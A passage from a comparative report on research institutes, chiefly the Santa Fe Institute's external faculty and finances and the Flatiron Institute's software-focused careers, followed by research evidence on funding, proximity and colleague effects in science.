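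The announcements set no teaching load or minimum stay. Li Vigni found that affiliates of complexity institutes typically spend a few weeks a year there, whereas mathematicians attend semester-long programmes. Some of the work is remote. When the computer scientist Dana Randall joined in 2025, Georgia Tech's *Dana Randall Named External Faculty at Santa Fe Institute* said she would collaborate virtually.

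External professors can do much more if they want to, such as mentoring postdocs and organising meetings, and some help to run the institute. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, became co-chair of its Science Board in 2022, according to Harvard Growth Lab's *Ricardo Hausmann named Science Board Co-Chair at Sante Fe Institute* (2022). The board advises the president and trustees on scientific strategy.

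In return they get a title, a place to visit and easy access to people outside their own field. Much of this contact happens in working groups, which are small meetings on one problem. In August 2025, for example, molecular biologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers spent four days on the rules that govern proteins, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Assembling the hidden rules of proteins*. The building's layout also encourages conversation. Bunk's *The Institute Different* reported that people had to walk through the common area, where visitors met for tea, to get from the reception to the offices.

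A meeting can also help researchers prepare a grant proposal. In March 2021 Melanie Moses, an external professor, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the institute, ran a week of online talks on the nature of intelligence, with 20 minutes of discussion after each 30-minute talk. A planning grant from the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting, where the organisers hoped to find partners for a much larger proposal, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Parallax Spring 2021* (2021).

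The institute has since added a post between resident and external professor, which it calls fractal faculty. Its president, David Krakauer, said these professors can stay for months or years. Trustees gave several million dollars to pay for them. Carlo Rovelli, a theoretical physicist, joined in 2023. Santa Fe Institute's *Parallax Spring 2024* (2024) reported that he liked the institute's focus on fundamental questions "without being trapped in a research program".

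Other organisations, including the University of Vermont's Complex Systems Center, have copied the external faculty model. According to *Vermont Complex Systems Center expands external faculty*, members serve five-year terms after a nomination and a vote. The criteria include existing collaborations with the centre and skill as a mentor.

### What an affiliate costs

| Group | Number | Term | Who pays the salary |
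|---|---|---|---|
| Resident faculty | 12 on average | Five years, renewable | The institute |
| Postdocs | 17 on average | Up to three years | The institute, partly from outside grants |
| External faculty | More than 100, at over 70 institutions | Three years in about 2010, renewable | Their main employer |

The institute also receives about 1,000 visitors a year. It spent $16.97 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*, a summary of its tax filings. That is about $132,000 for each of its 129 resident professors, postdocs and external professors, which is less than a university would normally spend to employ a professor.

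But the comparison is misleading, because most of these people are at the institute for only a few weeks a year. If each external professor spends three weeks a year there, 100 of them contribute about as much time as six full-time researchers. The cost per full-time researcher is then roughly $485,000. That figure overstates the cost of research alone, since the budget also covers visitors, summer schools, public lectures and work with companies.

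Most of the institute's money does not go to the external faculty. In 2024, salaries for residents, managers and other staff came to about $8 million, or 47 percent of spending. Universities pay for the external professors' careers, including the years of training and teaching that make them worth inviting, while the institute pays for the meetings and for a core of people who are there when visitors arrive.

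This arrangement is cheap for a new institute if universities already employ enough people who want to work on its subject. Li Vigni thinks the low cost helped the model spread. By 2012 there were more than 60 complexity institutes worldwide, many with little more than offices, computers and a few permanent staff.

### From Citicorp's question to an artificial stock market

John Reed, the head of Citicorp, suspected that conventional economics was missing something. He hoped new ideas might help the bank plan for sudden market shifts that the usual theories did not predict, according to the institute's history, which SourceWatch's *Santa Fe Institute* quotes. Reed gave the institute money, and in 1987 the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist Philip Anderson brought a small group from both fields to Santa Fe.

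The physicists questioned almost every talk the economists gave. Standard economic models assumed that people choose the best option and that markets settle into an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The physicists thought the economists relied too much on these assumptions and on mathematics for its own sake. Dillon reports that the exchanges were uncomfortable but useful to both sides. The economists had to re-examine their basic assumptions and methods, and the physicists faced questions far outside their field.

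About a year later the meeting grew into a research programme under the Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur. One of its best-known results was an artificial stock market, which Arthur published in 1997 with four colleagues, including the computer scientist John Holland. Each simulated trader had a set of rules for predicting the next price and acted on those that had recently worked best. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a method of Holland's, replaced each trader's worst rules with new ones made by altering or combining the better ones.

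When the traders revised their rules slowly, prices stayed close to the standard theory's predictions. When they revised their rules more often, some began to follow trends, and the market produced bubbles and crashes that nobody had programmed in. The model shows that traders who are only trying to predict prices can make a market unstable, though it does not prove that real bubbles start this way.

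The programme depended on the institute more than most work by affiliates does. Arrow, Anderson, Arthur and Holland came from different disciplines and universities, and they needed a place to meet, a sponsor and time for repeated conversations. The programme's effect on economics is harder to judge. Dillon thought the collaborations had changed both the practice of economics and the careers open to physicists. Yet more than 30 years after the first meeting, Arthur was still making the case against equilibrium, in an essay for *Nature Reviews Physics*, which few economists read.

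### Did complexity science find its general laws?

According to Li Vigni, the institute hoped until the mid-1990s to find a single theory of complex systems that would apply to both cells and economies. It has not found one. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan argued in *Scientific American* that the results fell far short of the publicity. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist involved since the institute's early days, complained to him of "tremendous hype". John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, had twice spent a week at the institute. He called its work on artificial life, which used computer programs to study how living things organise themselves, "basically a fact-free science".

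Other visitors objected to the physicists' attitude. After a workshop on the archaeology of the American Southwest, George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann that the organisers seemed to expect to teach archaeologists about complexity without learning much from them. Li Vigni agrees and regards the whole project as an attempt by physicists to take over other subjects. That is too sweeping for the economics programme, since Arthur and Arrow were economists, but the institute has always had many more physicists and computer scientists than social scientists.

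Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who took over as president soon after Horgan's article, told Dillon that many of the accusations were wrong, but she accepted that some researchers had answered questions about their work too vaguely. Under her, the institute put more emphasis on rigour and collaboration with experimenters, who had to work elsewhere because of the ban on laboratories. In its 1996 advertisement for postdocs, it offered special consideration to applicants who planned to collect data or do experiments at another institution.

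The institute has probably come closest to a general law in its research on scaling. Across species, an animal's energy use rises roughly in proportion to its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had known the pattern for decades. In 1997 two ecologists and Geoffrey West, a physicist who later became the institute's president, derived the exponent from the geometry of the branching networks that carry blood or sap.

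Extending the idea has been difficult. West and others started from one ideal tree and predicted how growth and competition would vary with size across a forest, but real trees differ from the ideal, and ecologists argued fiercely about the results. In 2021 West, Chris Kempes and Eddie Lee published a more flexible model in *PNAS* that can reproduce several patterns in plant growth and spacing. The model is useful, but it describes plants competing for resources and would not explain a stock market. The institute has been much more successful at developing methods and finding limited regularities like these than at producing the universal theory its founders wanted.

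### Would the affiliates have written the papers anyway?

The institute often counts its affiliates' success as its own. In 2021 its newsletter reported on a *PNAS* review of recent progress in social science, and Samuel Bowles, a resident professor, said it was extraordinary how many of the institute's scholars appeared in it. The newsletter's list included external professors, former external professors and collaborators, most of whom worked at universities, so it doesn't show that they did the work because of the institute.

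Some external faculty clearly did their well-known work before they joined. Robert May, an Oxford ecologist, joined in about 2010. His famous 1976 paper showing that simple models of animal populations can behave chaotically appeared eight years before the institute was founded. An institute that selects distinguished researchers will have distinguished affiliates even if it does nothing to help their research.

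Joint work between affiliates is better evidence, though it can also mislead. Bowles and Wendy Carlin of University College London created CORE, a widely used economics course, with several others who have held posts at the institute. But the institute appoints people who already work with its members, so a collaboration may have led to an appointment rather than resulted from it. The 1987 economics meeting is a stronger case because the disciplines had so little contact beforehand. Papers by Santa Fe's residents and postdocs are also easier to credit to the institute, and the forest study's three authors had all worked there full time.

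### Large gifts and the freeze of 2008

In 2008 the institute got about two thirds of its money from private sources and the rest from government grants. Grant reports in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that when the stock market fell that autumn, the institute froze staff salaries and postponed the renovation of a conference room. It also renegotiated the fees it paid visiting scientists, speakers and workshop participants. West, then in charge, called these measures a "preemptive strike". Donations had not yet collapsed, and he wanted to act before there was cause for panic.

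Income still varies widely from year to year. ProPublica lists revenue of $57.8 million in 2021, $11.4 million in 2022, $9.2 million in 2023 and $51.8 million in 2024. Spending was much steadier, though it rose from $10.5 million in 2020 to $17 million in 2024. The institute ran deficits in 2022 and 2023. The swings in revenue partly reflect accounting, since a nonprofit generally records a large pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years.

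The institute's reserves are stronger than that record suggests. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $84.4 million, or about five years of spending, compared with about 15 months for Arc. Some of that money is probably tied up in buildings or in gifts for particular purposes. But Santa Fe's net assets fell by $33.5 million in 2023, more than four times that year's deficit, perhaps because of a change to a large pledge.

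A fall in donations does less immediate harm to the external faculty than to the residents, because external professors don't lose their salaries. But visits and workshops are among the easiest things to cut, as the institute showed in 2008, and without them external professors have little connection to the institute beyond their title.

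## Flatiron Institute: theorists and software engineers inside a foundation

The Flatiron Institute in New York employs about 250 scientists itself, whereas the Santa Fe Institute pays for meetings and leaves its affiliates' salaries to their universities. Much of the Flatiron scientists' work is software and mathematical methods for other scientists to use. Flatiron is a division of the Simons Foundation, a private charity. Jim Simons, a mathematician who made his fortune in hedge funds, and his wife Marilyn founded the charity in 1994. It also gives grants to university researchers, so Flatiron, like Janelia, belongs to an organisation that funds science elsewhere.

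### Why scientific software falls into disrepair

A neuroscientist who records signals from a mouse's brain needs a program to work out which neurons fired. Recordings used to last 20 minutes, use a few electrodes and take up about 200 megabytes. A thousand electrodes can now produce terabytes, Williams writes in *You Get Ideas*. Leslie Greengard, who runs Flatiron's mathematics centre, told Williams that neuroscientists can't take three years off to build a better tool, and that mathematicians wouldn't necessarily find the problem exciting.

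At a university, the job of writing research software often goes to a graduate student, who may not be an expert programmer. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute*, grants rarely cover years of software development, and when the student leaves, nobody knows how to repair or extend the code. A postdoc could take it over, but hiring and tenure committees want new papers, and updating an old program seldom leads to one.

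The foundation stands to benefit from describing universities this way. But Joshua Bloom, a Berkeley astronomer with no connection to the foundation, told Williams that many of his colleagues stick to computations they already know how to do, which limits the questions they can ask. Arc's founders had much the same complaint about laboratory tools.

### From one centre to five

In June 2012 the Simonses invited about 20 scientists to an inn in upstate New York to suggest large collaborations that the foundation might fund. Ingrid Daubechies, a mathematician at Duke University, instead proposed an institute that would develop mathematical tools and software for very large datasets. She imagined it outside the foundation, but Jim Simons built it in-house because he wanted to take part in the discussions. He had spent his career analysing data, first as a codebreaker and then as an investor.

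The Simons Center for Data Analysis opened in 2013 under Greengard and worked on biology. In 2016 it became the first centre of the new Flatiron Institute. The foundation added centres for astrophysics that year, quantum physics in 2017, mathematics in 2018 and neuroscience in 2021, according to *Inside the Flatiron Institute* (Choi, 2025). The mathematics centre, with around 50 members, is meant to connect the others, because different sciences share some of the same problems. The equations for fluids apply to both cells and galaxies, for example. The newest unit is an initiative on catalysis, half the size of a centre and set to run for ten years. After that, Flatiron will decide whether to merge it into a centre, continue it or replace it with something new.

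Flatiron had 60 staff in 2017 and more than 150 in 2019, and is now roughly the size the foundation originally planned. In 2017 the foundation expected the institute to cost about $80 million a year, or $320,000 for each of 250 people. It probably costs more now, but the Simons Foundation's *Annual Report 2025 Edition* (2025) gives only the whole foundation's spending, which was $317.7 million that year. At the 2017 estimate, Flatiron would account for about a quarter of that.

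### Careers for people who write software

Flatiron's scientists are foundation employees and don't have to write grant applications, though those with a university affiliation may still apply for grants through the university. But they can't lead projects under the foundation's own grants, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics*, so they don't compete with university applicants for those awards.

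Postdocs and associate research scientists serve limited terms. According to the Simons Foundation's *Careers*, research scientists and senior research scientists generally do not, and the institute ranks them roughly with tenured professors. Their posts still lack the protection of tenure.

In Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Inaugural Celebration* (2017), Greengard described Flatiron as a permanent home for people who develop scientific software. The mathematics centre accordingly treats software as a form of research. Simons Foundation's job advertisement *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025) offers a research track and a software track with the same pay of $155,000 to $215,000, or $250,000 to $315,000 at the senior level. People on both tracks lead research programmes, receive research budgets and help to choose and review staff. Their role in staffing may matter most,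 because it gives programmers a say in whether the centre values programming when it hires.

Some of the programming jobs are temporary. Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Research Software Fellow, Center for Computational Astrophysics* (2025) advertised a fixed-term fellowship at $91,000. Simons Foundation's *Software Engineer Foundation Models for Science* offered a one-year job, with possible renewal, training large AI models. Flatiron may find it hard to keep such people. The top of its senior pay range in mathematics is $65,000 below the lowest base salary Arc offered the leader of its machine-learning team in 2026, though the jobs are not identical.

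The Scientific Computing Core, the institute's shared technical group, runs the computers and helps scientists use them. A scientist usually writes the first version of a program on a laptop. It may run badly on a cluster, where thousands of processors have to divide the work and exchange results, so the core's staff help adapt it. Andrew Millis, who co-directs the quantum physics centre, told Choi that the adapted version is sometimes 100 times faster. In 2019 the core had only nine engineers and data scientists. Other programmers work inside the centres, next to the people whose research they support.

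The core now offers 65,000 processor cores and 30 petabytes of storage, up from 28,000 and 10 petabytes in 2017. Technology companies have far more, and Millis said that Flatiron relies on better concepts, algorithms and code rather than trying to compete with them on hardware.

The Simons Foundation has also tried to get universities to create their own software posts. Its *Scientific Software Research Faculty Award* supports new faculty who spend no more than half their time on teaching and departmental computing. The university does not have to offer tenure, but the post must not have a fixed term.

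### Joint posts that usually end

By 2017 many of Flatiron's senior researchers had joint appointments at New York University (NYU), Columbia, Princeton or Stony Brook. Millis, for example, is also a professor at Columbia. For younger scientists, a joint appointment often leads to a full-time university job.

In 2019, New York University's physics department and Flatiron's astrophysics centre advertised one such post in *Joint Faculty and Associate Research Scientist Positions*. Candidates had to apply to both institutions, and a joint committee reviewed the applications. The successful candidate would be an assistant professor on NYU's tenure track and spend half their time at Flatiron for up to about six years, as long as the research went well. NYU would then consider them for a full-time tenured professorship.

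Three other advertisements offered similar arrangements: the Simons Foundation's *Associate Research Scientist, CCA (Joint with Cooper Union)*, New York University's *Joint Faculty and Research Scientist Position*, and the Simons Foundation's *Joint CUNY* (2026), for the graduate school of the City University of New York (CUNY). All four positions divide the person's time equally.

| University partner | Length of the Flatiron half | What follows |
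|---|---|---|
| NYU, physics (2019) | Up to about six years | NYU considers the person for full-time tenure |
| Cooper Union (2020) | Three years | Full-time post at Cooper Union |
| NYU, neuroscience (from 2022) | Three years, renewable | Depends on renewal; NYU decides on tenure |
| CUNY Graduate Center (2026) | Three years | Full-time post at CUNY |

Flatiron pays the CUNY professor $70,000 a year on top of the university salary. In a similar CUNY post in neuroscience, the professor takes on a full teaching load only after three years, according to CUNY Graduate Center's *Assistant Professor MS in Cognitive Neuroscience*. New professors therefore have more time for research while they start their own programmes.

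Perimeter's Associates, by contrast, are long-term members of its faculty, though it reviews them. Flatiron's shorter appointments should gradually bring people who know its methods into New York's departments, but the institute also loses colleagues it has helped to train. Flatiron's scientists also depend less than Perimeter's on a university post for research money, because the foundation pays for their work.

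Flatiron needs universities for doctoral students. NYU's departments each admit their own students, and *Doctoral studies in Computational/Theoretical Neuroscience at NYU* lists SueYeon Chung, who also works at Flatiron, among the faculty. Students at other universities can spend 4.5 months with the astrophysics centre under the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Center for Computational Astrophysics Pre-Doctoral Program*. This arrangement is much more limited than Perimeter's resident doctoral places.

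### From collected simulations to a general model

Physicists often study sound waves or merging stars by solving equations in many small time steps, which can take a lot of computing. An AI model trained on finished simulations can learn to predict the next steps directly, but most such models handle only one kind of problem. Shirley Ho, a senior scientist at Flatiron, wanted a model that could apply what it learned in one science to another. She compared this to learning an eighth language when you already know seven. Her project, Polymathic AI, started in 2023.

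The team first gathered 15 terabytes of simulations from scientists at Flatiron and elsewhere into a collection called the Well, which covers 19 physical scenarios. In 2025 it released Walrus, a model trained on that collection. Walrus predicts the motion of fluids and fluid-like systems, including merging stars and colonies of bacteria. The Simons Foundation reports that Walrus makes better long-term predictions than earlier models. The team and many outside astronomers also assembled 100 terabytes of astronomical observations before training a second model, AION-1, which can estimate a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation.

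The one-year engineering job described above included curating datasets and maintaining software as well as training models. A university group could have trained a model on its own simulations and published a paper, but it would have had much less reason to spend months making other people's simulations usable, since a hiring committee would mostly look at the paper. François Lanusse, who co-leads AION-1, said conventional funding agencies would not have made the project possible. He is not a neutral source, but a project that crosses so many disciplines fits badly with agencies that fund one discipline at a time.

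It is unclear how widely scientists use these models. The foundation's report describes what Walrus and AION-1 can do but doesn't give the number of users, and both are too new for citations to be much evidence of use. Lanusse said other groups were trying to build something similar to AION-1, which suggests interest in the idea more than use of the model.

HumanBase, an older project, is better evidence that Flatiron maintains what it builds. Olga Troyanskaya, who leads Flatiron's genomics group, had wanted to create it since she became a professor. It combines thousands of genetic datasets and uses machine learning to infer how genes work together in each human tissue. By 2019 the foundation described it as a tool that researchers had started to find indispensable. In 2026 the biology centre was recruiting an experienced engineer to lead the project, long after a student who worked on the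 original version would have graduated.

Flatiron also pays for work on community software such as Astropy, a free Python library that astronomers in many countries develop together. Simons Foundation's *Software Engineer, Astropy* advertised a job improving the library's long-term stability and maintaining its core packages. A 2026 advertisement from the Flatiron Institute added the task of developing good practice for AI-assisted programming, including how to review and test the code. AI makes new contributions much easier to write, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept them and keep them working.

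### When the funder is also the employer

Because the foundation also funds research elsewhere, Flatiron's theorists can work closely with experimenters it supports. In 2015 the foundation paid to set up a microscopy centre in Harlem that images frozen molecules with electron beams. The microscopes produce huge numbers of images from random angles, and Flatiron's researchers write algorithms to turn them into three-dimensional shapes. Some people are affiliated with both Flatiron and the centre.

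In 2023 Pilar Cossio and Sonya Hanson of Flatiron gave other developers a common test for methods that identify a protein's different shapes from images. They released 33,742 images of a single protein and asked participants to identify its shapes and how often each occurred. Nine groups submitted 41 entries. According to Hanson, nearly every group developing such methods took part.

Flatiron's own groups don't have to justify further funding to an outside grant committee. Williams noted that the foundation could pay for the institute without asking its staff for proposals, grant reports or short-term results. This lets a group spend years on a difficult program, but also on one that other funders would have been right to reject.

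The early appointments depended heavily on the judgement of the founder, Jim Simons. He offered David Spergel, then chair of Princeton's astrophysics department, the directorship of the astrophysics centre on the same day that Spergel led a half-day meeting at the foundation. Greengard received his offer a few days after giving a presentation. Both men were distinguished scientists, and the choices look sound, but Simons also told Williams that the foundation would not pursue anything he or Marilyn disliked.

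The foundation's communications director replied that decisions often follow long periods of planning. Marilyn Simons said scientists are very willing to advise funders, and the foundation regularly asks them to. Of the 14 trustees in its 2025 report, nine come from universities or scientific organisations, including Daubechies, and two are members of the Simons family. These trustees are well qualified to judge the foundation's overall direction, but they can't examine every group's work in detail. In the mathematics centre, the scientists who help review staff are colleagues of the people under review.

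Journals provide some outside review of Flatiron's work, as they do for any institute. Its software gets a further check, because scientists elsewhere can stop using a program that doesn't work. This check is more practical than what a theorist in quantum gravity usually gets, but it provides little evidence about whether the same money would have produced better software somewhere else.

### Since Jim Simons's death

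Jim Simons died in May 2024, as the Simons Foundation announced in *Remembering the Life and Careers of Jim Simons* (2024), but he had already given up day-to-day control. He had chaired the board and made the foundation's major scientific decisions, Spergel told Galvin in *There Are Two Possible Futures for American Science*. Spergel became president in 2021, reporting to the board. Simons and Simons (2021) explained in *Announcing the Launch of Simons Foundation 2.0* that they wanted a scientist in charge. Marilyn Simons, the previous president, now chairs the board. Flatiron is unlikely to be neglected under a president who helped build it, but he must also weigh its needs against those of university scientists.

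Flatiron's funding looks secure for now. At the end of 2025 the foundation had net assets of $4.1 billion, or about 13 years of spending at that year's rate, compared with five years for Santa Fe and 15 months for Arc at the end of 2024. Its investments earned about $400 million in both 2024 and 2025, more than it spent in either year. It also received $269 million in contributions in 2025, after none in 2024. But the foundation's accounts show no separate endowment for Flatiron, and its scientists depend on one board's continued support. Janelia also had a rich owner, but that did not prevent a decision to close two of its research programmes early.

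Flatiron depends on nearby universities too. Spergel once called New York the institute's "unfair advantage" because it has so many good ones to work with. Joint posts require those universities to hire, and he told Galvin that American universities were cutting hiring drastically. Advertised tenure-track jobs in mathematics fell from 150 in 2024 to 70 in 2025.

In response, the foundation agreed to pay for 55 faculty posts across New York State for three years. In August, the State University of New York named the first 16 people to hold these posts at its campuses (SUNY, 2026). The CUNY neuroscience post belongs to the same programme, so the foundation probably pays much of the university's half of the salary as well as Flatiron's half. After three years, CUNY will have to pay the whole salary itself.

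## Which features explain the institutes' results

The table compares the six institutes on the seven design questions.

| | Perimeter | Broad | Janelia | Arc | Santa Fe | Flatiron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and tenure | Perimeter employs and tenures its own faculty; universities do so for associates | Universities and hospitals, for professors | HHMI; no tenure | Arc; any tenure comes from a university | The institute, for residents; no tenure | Simons Foundation; no tenure, but senior posts are usually open-ended |
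| Place of work | 27 full time, 20 associates part time | 23 core researchers on site, 350+ associate members elsewhere | One campus | 9 core researchers on site, 17 affiliates mostly at universities | About 12 residents, 100+ external faculty elsewhere | About 250 scientists on site, some half time |
| Money and outside grants | Governments and donors; grants mainly through a university post | Mostly grants and contracts | HHMI; no outside grants | Donors; grants optional for the core | Donors and grants | Simons Foundation; grants only through a university |
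| Doctoral degrees | Partner universities | Home institutions | Partner universities; very few students | Three partner universities | None of its own | Universities, mostly nearby |
| Shared technical group | No large one | Platforms | Shared facilities and project teams | Technology Centers | No large one | Scientific Computing Core |
| Review and exit | Regular reports; associates keep a university chair | Professors keep a university or hospital post | Review at five years; most people eventually leave | Review at eight years; none yet | Renewable terms | Internal review; most joint posts end in a university job |
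| Control | Board from business and universities | Own board; founding partners can block large endowment withdrawals | HHMI | Own board | Trustees | Simons Foundation's board |

All six institutes keep a core of researchers at one site, have relied on private gifts, and leave universities to award doctorates. Four have a substantial shared technical group. Perimeter, Janelia, Arc and Flatiron also pay for most of their core researchers' work, so those researchers rarely have to apply for grants.

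The institutes differ on other points. Perimeter grants tenure, but Janelia does not. Broad depends on outside grants, which Janelia forbids. Janelia puts nearly everyone on one campus, while Santa Fe has about eight times as many external faculty as residents. An institute can evidently do good work with or without tenure, and with or without outside grants, so neither choice alone explains the results.

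The features the institutes share are no more reliable as an explanation, because some forgotten institutes presumably also had both a rich founder and a handsome building.

### Why a good record proves little

The institutes mostly hire people who have already done well. Perimeter rejects nearly all applicants for its postdoctoral posts, and several of Arc's core researchers had won major awards before they arrived. The institutes also tend to spend more per person than a university department would. Most are near strong universities, whose seminars and students they can use without paying for them. Any of these advantages could produce an impressive list of papers even if the institute's rules made no difference.

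A hypothetical example shows how much hiring alone can affect an institute's results. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A hundred of them each write four highly cited papers in five years, wherever they work, and the other 900 average half a highly cited paper each. An institute hires 20 of the 1,000. The last column compares their output per person with that of the 980 researchers it did not hire.

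| Stars among the 20 hires | True effect of the institute | Highly cited papers per hire | Ratio to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 15 | Raises output by 20 percent | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 18 | None | 3.7 | 4.6 |

In the table's invented example, an institute that does nothing for its researchers still looks almost four times as productive as the rest of the field. An institute that helps them looks only slightly more productive than that one, and three luckier hires would have raised its apparent productivity nearly as much. Perimeter's papers reach the most-cited 1 percent about twice as often as Canadian physics papers in general, a smaller gap than any in the table. The invented numbers aren't evidence about Perimeter, but they illustrate why its citation figures can't settle whether it helps its researchers.

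To separate the effect of working conditions from that of ability, a study can compare equally able researchers who worked under different conditions, or use an event that changed researchers' conditions regardless of their ability. Economists have done both, though not for any of the six institutes. The closest case involves the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owns Janelia.

### Long funding and tolerance of failure

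In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that one anyway, and it worked within four years. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

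In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) ask whether more forgiving funding leads more scientists to take risks. They studied 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically funded an investigator for five years and usually renewed the appointment at least once. It funded the person rather than a project, so an investigator could abandon a failing project without asking permission. Investigators whose appointments were not renewed received two more years of funding. The standard NIH grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

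The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The HHMI investigators had stronger records even before HHMI appointed them, averaging 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 percent against 3.7 for the prizewinners. Selection may therefore explain some of the difference in their later results.

Azoulay and colleagues adjusted in two steps for differences between HHMI investigators and the prizewinners they were compared with. First, they gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI investigators and left out 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. Reweighting alone reduced the estimated effects by about a third. They then compared the change in each investigator's output after appointment with the change among similar prizewinners. By this comparison, HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39 percent and the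 number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent.

The second figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44 percent. But every method used gave a positive estimate, and a larger one for top papers than for papers in general.

HHMI's investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is hard to explain if HHMI simply chose the best scientists, since better scientists should have fewer failures. The investigators also moved into newer topics and changed subject more than the prizewinners did. However, the study cannot rule out that the selection committee chose people who were about to take risks anyway.

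For three years after appointment, the two groups' output was about the same, and HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. This matters for the design of term appointments, because a strict review in year three would have come before any difference in output appeared. HHMI's first review was lenient. It ended about 15 percent of appointments, with no clear relation to how much the scientist had published. The second review ended 28 percent of the remaining appointments, and by then publications counted heavily.

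Arc's eight-year terms fit this pattern well. Janelia's five-year first term leaves less time, particularly for someone who has to set up a laboratory.

HHMI offered long funding, a lenient first review and the freedom to change projects as a package, so the study cannot show which had the largest effect. The package also included a lot of money. HHMI was spending about $1.6 million a year on each investigator in 2006, while the average standard NIH grant provided $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007. Many laboratories hold more than one grant, but the gap is still wide, and HHMI's investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. The study also covered only exceptional life scientists, nearly all of whom ran laboratories. A theorist has no laboratory to close when a grant ends, so longer funding might change a theorist's choices less.

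The investigators also kept working at their universities and other home institutions, so the results support long, flexible funding but don't show whether a funder should build its own campus. If anything, they support funding more investigators, which HHMI could have done instead of building Janelia.

### New neighbours

The founders of Arc, Janelia and Santa Fe all expected people who share a building to start working together. This is hard to test, because people who already want to work together will try to get offices near each other.

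The Jussieu campus in Paris was full of asbestos, which France banned from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers. From 1997, a separate public body moved laboratories around so that it could clean the buildings, often at short notice and with little regard for whom they wanted as neighbours. The work took 17 years. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) tracks the laboratories' joint work using 39,527 publications.

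During the study period, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building and 248 pairs were separated. Sharing a building made a pair 3.5 times as likely to publish together. The effect was strongest for pairs that would otherwise have been least likely to meet, such as those working on very different topics.

The absolute increase was small because joint papers were rare. In an average year, only 0.4 percent of all possible pairs published together. If the 383 pairs that became neighbours started from that average, the moves would have raised the number collaborating from one or two a year to about five. Pairs that came to share a building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter of their field, though the quality of their joint papers also varied more.

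Laboratories that had shared a building mostly kept collaborating after one of them moved, although their topics and reading became less similar. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes this as evidence that people need to be near each other to form a working relationship but not to maintain it.

A short meeting might provide much of the benefit of sharing a building at a fraction of the cost. Catalini cites an experiment at a single university in which organisers put randomly chosen scientists in the same room for 90 minutes to exchange information. This made them 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together. The result supports Santa Fe's reliance on workshops, although a joint application may not lead to a discovery.

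Having administrators choose the neighbours also had a drawback. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share of its work done with other laboratories on campus fell by about two percentage points. Its scientists worked more with each other, perhaps because their new neighbours were less useful to them than the old ones. To benefit from new contacts, an institute has to choose people who have something to offer each other, not just put them in one building.

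The Jussieu study covers a whole science campus, including mathematics, physics and computer science. Theoretical laboratories moved early because they had little equipment to transport. One theorist estimated losing a week to the move. The main result is an average over all the laboratories, so the effect on mathematicians alone could be larger or smaller.

### Losing good colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years German universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Some mathematics departments, including Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody.

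The dismissals were not based on how productive the remaining scientists were, so they can be used to test whether having excellent colleagues nearby makes a scientist more productive. If such colleagues do help, those who stayed at Göttingen should have done worse after 1933 than scientists at universities that had lost no one. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, looked for this effect among physicists, chemists and mathematicians across Germany from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign of it, even for people who had lost outstanding colleagues. In a 2009 draft of the study, he also counted only colleagues in the same speciality, such as other theoretical physicists, and found the same.

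This result complicates the case for bringing many brilliant theorists together in one place. It is among the few findings on research organisation that cover mathematicians directly, and it comes from an event outside their control.

In the same draft, however, Waldinger estimated that losing a co-author of average quality cut a physicist's output by about 13 percent and a chemist's by 16.5 percent. The effect came entirely from people who had published together in the previous four years, many of whom worked at different universities. Mathematicians in the 1930s wrote too few joint papers for him to make the same estimate for them.

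Doctoral students depended much more on the people around them. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed students who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, tracking some of them into the 1980s. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. A rise in quality of one standard deviation, a large but realistic difference between departments, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the thesis in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 citations over a career, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

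Part of this may reflect the shock of losing a supervisor midway through a thesis, which a student at a permanently weaker department would not suffer. Even so, the contrast between students and professors makes sense. Waldinger suggests that young researchers rely on their department because they do not yet have a network outside it. A professor who loses a colleague can still write to researchers in other cities whom a student may not know.

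These findings are compatible with those from Paris, where laboratories kept collaborating after a move separated them. Losing colleagues did professors in Germany no measurable harm unless they had recently published together. The German study could not measure the benefit of meeting somebody new, because the dismissals only took colleagues away and universities left most of the posts empty for years.

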